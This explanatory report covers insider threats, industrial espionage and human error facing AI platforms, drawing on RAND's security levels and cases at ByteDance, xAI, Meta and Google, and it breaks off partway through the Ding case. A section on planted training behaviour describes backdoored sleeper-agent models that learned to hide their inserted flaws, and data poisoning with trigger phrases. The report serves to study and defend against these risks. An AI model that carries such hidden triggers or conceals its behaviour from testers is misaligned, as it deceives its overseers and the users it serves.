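# Insider threats, industrial espionage and human error as risks to AI platforms

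## What an AI platform holds and who can reach it

An AI platform consists of the models, code, data, hardware and services a company uses to build and run artificial intelligence, together with the controls around them. Three kinds of risk to such a platform come from people. An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access, whether an employee, contractor, supplier or partner, will knowingly misuse it to spy, or to steal, alter or sabotage parts of the platform. Industrial espionage is the covert taking of a company's secrets to benefit a rival, which may be another firm or have state backing. Human error is an action, or a failure to act, that causes unintended harm. These risks can overlap, since a spy may recruit an insider or may get in through a carelessly chosen setting without needing one.

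### What there is to lose

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against enormous quantities of text. The developer then loads the weights onto servers and runs them to answer requests, a step called inference. Customers never receive the weights. They send text through an API, a programming interface that returns only the model's answer, and the developer can monitor that interface and block requests it does not want to serve.

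In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author on the best-known study of the problem, points out that a thief can run a stolen model outside the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Theft also makes economic sense. Nevo's study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). At those prices, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before the running costs equalled the cost of training GPT-4. The figures are old and leave out talent and infrastructure, but they would have to change a great deal to make theft uneconomic.

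Thieves may also want methods, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, deals with these methods. Between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model with it, but the method can improve every model they train from then on. Methods are also far easier to carry away than weights, which can fill terabytes. Some of the most valuable ideas in the field could be passed on in a casual conversation.

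The platform also holds system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer places ahead of each user's text, and safety filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Security engineers classify damage to any asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone learns or copies what they should not, integrity when the asset is no longer what its owner meant it to be, and availability when the people who need it cannot use it.

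| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An outsider runs the model without safeguards | The model carries a behaviour its developer did not intend | The service stops; without a backup, the company must train again |
| Training code and methods | Competitors save years of research | Later models inherit the flaw | Research halts |
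| Training data | Rivals learn what the company collected or bought | Planted examples distort what the model learns | The company cannot retrain, or check what the model learned from |
| Customer data | Users' conversations and files reach strangers | The model works from false records | Customers lose their own material |
| System prompts and serving settings | Outsiders read the instructions and look for gaps | One edit changes the answers that all users get | The model runs without its instructions, or not at all |
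| Safety filters and logs | Attackers learn what the company watches for | Harmful requests pass, or the record of them disappears | Nobody can see misuse or reconstruct it later |
| Business plans | A rival learns prices or launch dates | Managers decide on false figures | Work stalls |

The harms in these columns differ in how soon anyone notices them. An outage is obvious. A theft is harder to notice because the original stays in place, and the stolen copy cannot be recovered. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A quiet alteration may be the hardest to find, since nothing is missing and the system still works.

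### Who can get in

Nevo estimated to Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people could access the weights in 2024, even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. He attributed this to the work staff do rather than to sloppiness. Model developers run and modify the weights all day, infrastructure engineers move them across thousands of processors, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, often want to examine them directly.

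Other staff reach the platform by less obvious routes. Administrators grant and withdraw permissions, so they can often open things that their own work never requires. Executives see the business plans and can overrule a refusal from someone junior. Least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task needs, is meant to limit such access, and RAND recommends it even at the lowest of its five levels of protection. By the third level, the recommendations include numerical limits. No more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted wanted the total reduced to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

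People who work for other organizations can also have access. Outside specialists configure servers or manage a company's cloud spending, and code-hosting firms and security vendors can often read the code they store or scan. Cloud suppliers own the machines on which many developers train and serve their models. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner and said other third parties had access through the API, so that weights and source code stayed under control. Data suppliers know what the developer has bought and could tamper with it before delivery. External evaluators may get the broadest access, because a useful test of insider risk requires it. RAND recommends giving an elite outside team the system design, the code and a set of employee credentials. When a customer runs the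 model on its own premises, the customer's staff also have access.

A supplier with weak security can do as much damage as a malicious one. Attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to breach the US government's personnel office, where they took tens of millions of background-check records. Some access on a modern platform also belongs to software rather than people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can see the whole codebase, may show employees material they have no right to see.

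### Access and intent

Most incidents can be sorted by whether the person had authorised access and whether they intended the harm. The examples below come from RAND's catalogue. Only one concerns AI staff, and the rest are corporate and government cases.

| | Intended the harm | Did not intend the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Had authorised access** | Malicious insider: a Motorola software engineer stole trade secrets before boarding a plane to China, and received a four-year prison sentence in 2012 | Human error: Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, as the press reported in 2023 |
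| **Had no authorised access** | Outside attacker: Operation Aurora used targeted phishing (deceptive messages) to reach the trade secrets of Google and other US companies | Accidental recipient: millions of emails meant for the US military (.mil) went to addresses in Mali (.ml) |

The bottom right-hand cell makes sense only if one separates the sender's conduct from the recipient's. When an email was misaddressed to Mali, the sender made the mistake. The recipient had no right to the message and had done nothing to obtain it, but the secret was still exposed.

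Industrial espionage has no cell of its own because the term describes a purpose. A spy can break in from outside or work through an employee, who may not know it. RAND stresses that a recruiter need not reveal whom he works for and can fit his story to the target's beliefs, for example by appealing for openness to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or by offering a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is moving too fast. Such a person acts deliberately but does not intend to help a foreign service. Stolen passwords can also make an outsider look like an insider, since an intruder who logs in as an engineer appears in the company's records as that engineer. A defence that depends on knowing in advance which cell a person belongs to will therefore fail in some of the cases that matter most.

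### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The 2024 report is now a common reference because it gives companies and governments shared terms for an attacker's strength and the protection that should match it. Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at companies building the most advanced models, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies, six from the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. The other two specialised in insider threats.

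From these interviews and from published cases the authors compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector made the list if the authors found a real instance of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for instances that remain secret. The nine categories are:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
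- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

Only the last category is explicitly about people. It has five vectors: bribes and cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, leverage over the organisation as a whole, and access approved by the organisation's leaders. RAND acknowledges that this count understates the human share, because mistakes are filed under other categories. Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), exposed credentials, wrong configurations, forgotten extra copies, software that nobody updated and malicious devices that somebody plugs in also depend on a person's choice or mistake, which brings the total to eleven of the 38 vectors.

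The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security, so an attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance than the score indicates. Each class has a matching security level. A protective measure usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

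| Attacker class | Rough upper limit of the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
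| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The third row includes insiders, although a disgruntled researcher has nothing like a million dollars or ten accomplices and relies on access instead. RAND grouped insiders with outside teams that have those resources because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 may therefore have followed every good practice against outside hackers and still have no claim to withstand its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers employees acting alone or for a criminal group, but those recruited by a major intelligence service belong further down the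 table.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and on the feasibility of ordinary digital intrusion. Their scores for human intelligence, physical access and supply chains varied widely, although they agreed that insiders were a significant danger. They disagreed almost completely about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously described an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. It offered the levels as a tool for calibration and expressly not as a standard, which matters when a developer claims to have reached one.

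The scale is also narrow. The 2024 report covers only one of the 21 cells in the table of assets above, the confidentiality of weights, and its July 2026 sequel adds a second, the confidentiality of methods. The sequel draws on twenty experts, who took part in a workshop in May 2025 or contributed separately, and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new and specific to know-how. The new ones include former employees, glances over a shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in conversation. Workshop participants worried most about human intelligence gathering. The experts also rated several vectors as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, including exposed credentials, misconfigurations and former employees. The sequel attributes the success of these vectors mainly to failures of people and process on the defender's side.

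For weights, though, the sequel builds on the 2024 levels without replacing them, so they still reflect a judgement made that year. RAND warned at the time that it was probably underestimating the threat, because the most advanced operations seldom become public. The attacker classes are also based on numbers of people and months, so a group that can hand part of the work to AI systems is presumably stronger than its headcount implies.

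### Rules that people follow and barriers that hold anyway

RAND's security levels differ in how they keep model weights on company systems. At SL1, employees are "expected to keep sensitive information on organization devices" and the company trusts them to do so. This rule relies on compliance, so it works only as long as everyone remembers it, understands it and wants to obey it. At SL3, even authorised users can reach the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying difficult. This is a platform-level barrier, a control built into the system itself, and it applies whatever the user intends. A cap on how much data can leave a protected server is another such barrier.

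RAND recommends at SL3 that companies enforce security policies in code wherever feasible, citing the misdirected military email as an example. Everyone who typed .ml instead of .mil presumably knew the right address, and a mail system that blocked the wrong domain would have caught the mistake without relying on anyone to be more careful. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a stronger example: security-minded staff know not to plug in a stray USB stick, but anyone can spend $180 on an ordinary-looking USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Training staff to avoid unknown sticks doesn't protect against the cable. A port that accepts only approved devices should stop both, whether the employee is careless, deceived or trying to steal something.

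Many research tools in common use in 2024, including popular debugging and interpretability software, needed full access to the weights, so they could not run behind the interfaces that RAND proposed. An administrator can also weaken a barrier, by mistake or on purpose, unless the change needs a second person's approval. Know-how is even harder to protect, because no server setting can stop a researcher who understands a method from describing it in conversation.

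## Insiders who sabotage, alter or leak AI systems

Many employers borrow their insider-threat terms from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected insider cases since 2001. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) defines insider threat as the potential for someone who "has or had authorized access" to use it in a way that could harm the organisation, whether maliciously or unintentionally. This includes an engineer who picks a wrong setting as well as one who steals. CERT has long used a narrower definition for the malicious insider, which covers a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access, deliberately uses or exceeds it, and thereby damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems.

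This category excludes intruders who use stolen passwords, because they are not insiders, and careless employees, because they do not intend harm. City News Service's *Worker Fired for Using AI at Work Wins 46,000 Yuan* describes a Beijing court case about an employee without such intent. An insurance company had dismissed the employee, surnamed Wu, for uploading a table of audit issues to an outside AI tool, which it called a leak of company secrets. The company's own rules required an intent to leak, and the judges found none. Wu wanted to finish a presentation faster, and her superiors had recommended the tool. The company had to keep her on and pay her more than 46,000 yuan.

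Intent was harder to settle in what Chinese prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao (星岛头条) reports the details in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). An engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-made short dramas. In the summer of 2024, his company told his department three times to move its files to a new group of servers, after which it would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the notices. In September he logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked, ordered the deletion of files belonging to the AI games department, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material and models the company had developed itself.

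Wang insisted that he had thought the data was useless. Prosecutors produced messages in which he had promised the company's computing power to an acquaintance, and concluded that he was clearing space for that man's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. By the prosecutors' account, he had no particular wish to harm the games department. CERT's definition still covers him, because it requires deliberate misuse of access and resulting damage, but not an intent to cause that damage. The words "or had" in the definition also matter, because Wang had lost his permission but nobody had disabled his password.

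### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) gives the most widely used account of how an employee becomes an attacker. In its model, risk builds up over time. Some people bring predispositions to the job, which Shaw lists in a later overview as personality and psychiatric problems, previous violations and risky social connections. A stressor follows, such as a demotion, a debt or a divorce. The person then begins to behave in ways that colleagues notice, perhaps by quarrelling or testing the rules. The employer ignores the behaviour or punishes it clumsily, and the aggrieved employee starts to plan an attack.

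The order can vary. A manager's bad response can itself be the stressor, and other influences, such as a trusted colleague, can pull someone off the path at any point.

The evidence consists mainly of reviews of past cases. One of the earliest, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), examined 49 acts of computer sabotage for CERT and the US Secret Service. It found that 85% of the insiders had held a grievance beforehand and 59% had already left the organisation by the time of the sabotage. Analysts who work on such cases also report that the model matches what they see.

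But these studies looked only at known attackers, so they show how common grievances are among saboteurs. An employer needs to know how many people with grievances become saboteurs. Suppose that 200 people in a company of 2,000 have a stressful year and a quarrel with a manager, and that one of them will attack. Even if the model described that attacker perfectly, it would also fit the 199 who will do nothing. Stress and resentment are common at work, and more so in a field where teams compete for scarce processors. PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, has studied whether the department could use the model's predispositions to screen applicants, and its director presented psychological screening of more or even all applicants as one way to reduce attacks. Screening for predispositions is the least convincing use of the model, because they come earliest on the path to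 an attack and most people who have one never go further.

Some organisational psychologists object to the idea of a single path. They regard insider attacks as a product of normal relations between people at work, with several possible motives, and they doubt that attackers stand out from their groups as much as the model implies. A researcher who leaks out of conviction may have no grievance or troubled history. The model is more useful as advice to managers, because dealing with complaints fairly and early helps employees who would never attack as well as the rare one who might, and the employer doesn't have to work out which is which.

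### The ByteDance training jobs

The fullest public record of an insider interfering with AI training comes from a case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tian Keyu, a graduate student, interned in its commercialisation technology team until the company dismissed him in August 2024. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. That November the company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It also reported him to his university and to two Chinese business-ethics associations. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, an unnamed company source said Tian had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing during the investigation.

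Much larger figures were already circulating. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and claimed that the sabotage had affected a cluster of more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 processors. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline. ByteDance called the claims about processors and losses exaggerated and, as SCMP reported, denied any effect on its commercial projects, online operations or large language models. ByteDance had reasons to play down the incident, but it also had a reason to claim as much as it could in court, where it sought about a ninth of that $10 million.

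Tian gave his side of the story in a podcast in October 2026, shortly after investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, compares his account with the others. Tian now admits that he stopped or froze another intern's programs, using code he had asked GPT to write. He says the intern had been occupying colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their work, and that the team's leader had done nothing about complaints. Tian called his own conduct wrong and impulsive, and described it as answering violence with violence. He denies that he wanted processors for himself.

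A group of former colleagues then circulated a reply, summarised in *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. The three accounts differ widely.

| | ByteDance in 2024 | Tian in 2026 | The former colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July | About five times in some ten days | Four months |
| Target | One research project | One intern's programs | A research project on at most 100 processors, then Goku, a larger video-generation project |
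| Motive | Discontent over resources | Defending colleagues | They reject his talk of rough justice |

The colleagues describe three months in which Goku's training kept failing and nobody could tell why. When a few machines out of many malfunction, the cause may be hardware, data, settings or code, and intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. The team reran jobs and read logs, but even when training recovered, they could not be sure that a repair had worked. On 30 July, someone looking into another failure noticed odd changes on one machine to the code that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, colleagues found what they took to be sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. They also allege that he had sat in on the meetings where the team tried to find the fault.

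Three people signed the document. 凤凰网科技 checked their GitHub pages and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku project, which is good evidence of who wrote the document but weaker evidence that everything in it is true. The three also accuse Tian of passing off an openly available image model as the result of his own project, which used more than a thousand processors. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when the article appeared.

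The court of first instance treated the matter as a breach of contract. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. Reports differ on whether he also loses his pay. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on the ruling itself, that the court also ordered him to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan already corresponds to three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs. He also says he never denied his conduct, which contradicts what the company source said in 2024. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

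An insider did interfere with training and has admitted it, but how long he did so and how much damage he caused remain unclear. His version fits the critical path very closely, with a grievance, a complaint and a leader who failed to act, but he also gains the most from telling it that way. If his colleagues' version is right, sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault can go on for months, and the team looking for the cause may include the person who created it.

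### The edits to Grok's prompt

A change to a system prompt reaches every user at once, whereas sabotage of training takes time to show. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change.

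In May Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. This time xAI published a statement, which said that someone had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies. It did not name the person or directly mention an employee, but the remedies it announced were aimed at its own staff. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

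According to Babuschkin, nothing prevented one employee from changing the prompt alone in February. xAI said that someone circumvented an existing review process in the May incident. That is a more serious failure, because people may trust a control more than they should if it can be bypassed. It is uncertain whether either person was a malicious insider in CERT's sense. The February employee apparently meant well, but used the access deliberately and damaged the product's integrity. Outsiders have only the company's account of both incidents.

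Publishing the prompt lets anyone compare its versions, but this reveals a problem only if the published prompt is the one in use and the problem lies in the prompt. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours. xAI had announced its round-the-clock monitoring team two months earlier.

### Leaks by people with permission

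Companies deliberately give testers, customers and researchers access to their systems. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies had already spread. It never publicly identified the leaker, and many of the recipients it had approved could have been responsible.

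Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar and surprisingly strong model to the file-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own model, but this did not get the model back. Mensch responded with good humour and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

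In November 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its video generator, leaked access to it through a public page that anyone could use. They were protesting what they saw as unpaid publicity work for the company. OpenAI was able to shut off access after about three hours because the artists had only permission to send requests to the model, not a copy of its weights. The recipients of LLaMA's and Mistral's weights had the files themselves, so the companies could threaten consequences under a contract but could not delete the copies.

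Contractors can destroy data as well as leak it. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had worked for a firm that hosts data for federal agencies. The firm dismissed them in February 2025, and prosecutors allege that within minutes Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases holding government information. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes a decade earlier, which fits the "previous violations" on Shaw's list. The case concerns government records rather than an AI platform, but it involves the same weakness that Wang exploited in Beijing, a login that still worked after its user had lost the right to use it. Agencies and AI developers that use suppliers therefore depend on those suppliers to close accounts quickly.

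### Behaviour planted in training

The Beijing deletion and the changes to Grok had visible effects. An insider who works on training could in principle make a less visible change by teaching a model a hidden behaviour, often called a backdoor, that appears only in response to a particular cue, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

Defenders can watch for theft because a thief has to copy files and move them out of the company's systems, and large files take time to move. Even someone who steals documents, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did, leaves records of what he copied. An insider who plants a behaviour in a model doesn't have to move anything out. The behaviour enters as training data or code, through the same channels as everyone else's work, and the company itself then delivers it to customers. Export limits therefore don't stop it. Engineers also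 can't find it by reading the weights, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from billions of numbers.

Testing may miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger turns up by chance in one request out of a billion, testers who try a million varied requests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it even once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). An insider may also know which tests the company runs.

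Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, then applied the usual safety training. The behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers ran a further round of training to find and penalise the bad behaviour, the models partly learned to recognise the trigger better and so hide the flaw. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the behaviour themselves, an advantage a real defender would not have. Anthropic researchers later reported that simple measurements of such models' internal activity could detect when the bad behaviour was about to appear, though this was also in models built for the purpose.

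In a second experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The number hardly varied between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. This suggests that an insider might need to plant only a small number of bad examples, even in a very large training set. However, gibberish is a crude and harmless effect, and nobody has shown that a subtler one would need so few.

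Defenders do better when they can see how a model was trained. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A company therefore needs a record of what went into each model and who put it there, stored where the people who train models cannot alter it. The record would also help investigators distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, which they may not be able to do from the finished model alone.

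There is no publicly known case of an employee planting a backdoor in a leading commercial model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a successful backdoor would go undetected.

### An employee who warns a regulator

Suppose a safety engineer finds test results that point to a serious danger in a model, her managers release it anyway, and she sends the results to a regulator. Taken literally, CERT's three conditions make her a malicious insider, because she had authorised access, used it deliberately and sent confidential information outside the company.

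The definition is flawed and should depend on whether an insider misused their access, judged by what they took, whom they gave it to and whether the law allowed it. An exception for good motives would not fix it, because leakers often believe in their cause, and so may people recruited by a foreign service. An engineer who gives an authority the results that show a danger has done something quite different from one who posts the model's weights online to prove the same point.

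Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality even from regulators. A report on a dangerous capability may explain how to misuse the model, and an agency may store it less securely than the developer would. The engineer who reports it may have seen one alarming test and missed others that put it in context. Staff who expect their drafts to reach the authorities may also write less candidly about risk, which would make the company less safe.

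One argument for disclosure is that hardly anyone outside AI companies can see their tests, and the managers who decide whether to act on a warning also have a launch date to meet. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. A month earlier, Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. I think insiders should be allowed to make disclosures to a regulator.

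 The arguments for secrecy are mostly arguments about how to disclose, and a secure channel to a competent authority answers most of them.

As of late 2026, the law protects some of these disclosures. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields a person from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't stop the employer from dismissing the person, and it offers little protection if the danger involves no illegal conduct.

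California went further with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most computationally demanding models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The statute covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example would probably qualify, but a colleague in another department who came across the same results might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports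 of suspected illegality. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that proposed wider protection.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest, even if no law has been broken.

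None of these rules settles how to treat a document that an employee shares with outside experts rather than an authority. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He says he had sent a paper on safety preparations, with the sensitive parts removed, to three outside researchers for comment. He also says OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for telling its board that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

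## Industrial espionage in law: the Ding case

The United States has no crime called industrial espionage. Its prosecutors and companies rely on trade secret law, which leaves AI companies free to learn a great deal about each other. The main test of that law in AI is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of doing so to benefit China's government. Seven months later the judge threw out the second part of the verdict.

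### What a company may learn from a rival

Competitive intelligence is the lawful collection of information about a competitor. An AI company can read another's papers and patents, search its job advertisements for hints about the next product, or buy a subscription and test the model. US trade-secret law expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. Contracts can be stricter. Developers' terms of service usually forbid customers from using the model's answers to train a competing model (distillation), but a customer who breaks those terms hasn't necessarily stolen a trade secret.

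People also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and this is mostly legal. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids almost all agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets, doesn't allow a judge to bar someone from taking a new job. A judge can attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. An engineer who has spent three years learning how to keep ten thousand processors busy can therefore do the same work for a rival the following week, but she can't take the design documents with her or, in most American courts, write them out again from memory.

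Skill and secrets are hard to separate in a field where so much of the value lies in know-how. Suppose an engineer changes jobs and remembers that her old employer spent six months on a training method that failed. She won't propose it to her new employer, who saves six months. She took no documents, and she can't choose to forget the failure. Lawyers call this knowledge of what failed "negative know-how". The federal definition of a trade secret is probably broad enough to include it, but strictly enforcing that definition here would come close to forbidding her to change jobs.

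That definition has two main conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. A company that leaves its plans on an open web page has no trade secret in them, however valuable they are.

### The two federal crimes

Two sections of the US criminal code punish the theft of trade secrets. Both cover physically taking a secret, copying or sending it without authorisation, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. Neither requires that anyone use the secret. They differ in the intent they require. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for an individual on each count.

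| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to gain | Anyone other than the owner; the gain must be economic | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one; any kind of benefit counts |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner | No such requirement |
| Link to trade | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such requirement |
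| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Maximum for an organisation | A fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | A fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A private start-up isn't one merely because it is in Shanghai, so an engineer who steals trade secrets for its benefit commits theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage, unless something else ties the theft to a foreign state. That connection decided Ding's case. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* treats it as the only difference between the two offences, which isn't quite right, because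 the statute also sets separate conditions for ordinary theft.

### How Ding took the documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains large models. The jury found that he had stolen trade secrets about the technology in those data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (processors it designs for AI), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. In RAND's terms, he stole methods, and nobody has accused him of taking model weights.

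Ding copied material from internal documents into his own files and uploaded these to his personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and ended on 2 May 2023, according to the indictment, as reported by NDTV Profit. His job entitled him to read much of what he copied. Prosecutors eventually put the total at 1,255 documents, an average of three or four a day, which is easy to miss in a large company's ordinary traffic.

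About a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint names as Rongshu. He visited it late in 2022 and, according to prosecutors, was joining its meetings with investors by December. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive. He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, his former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it appear that Ding was at work.

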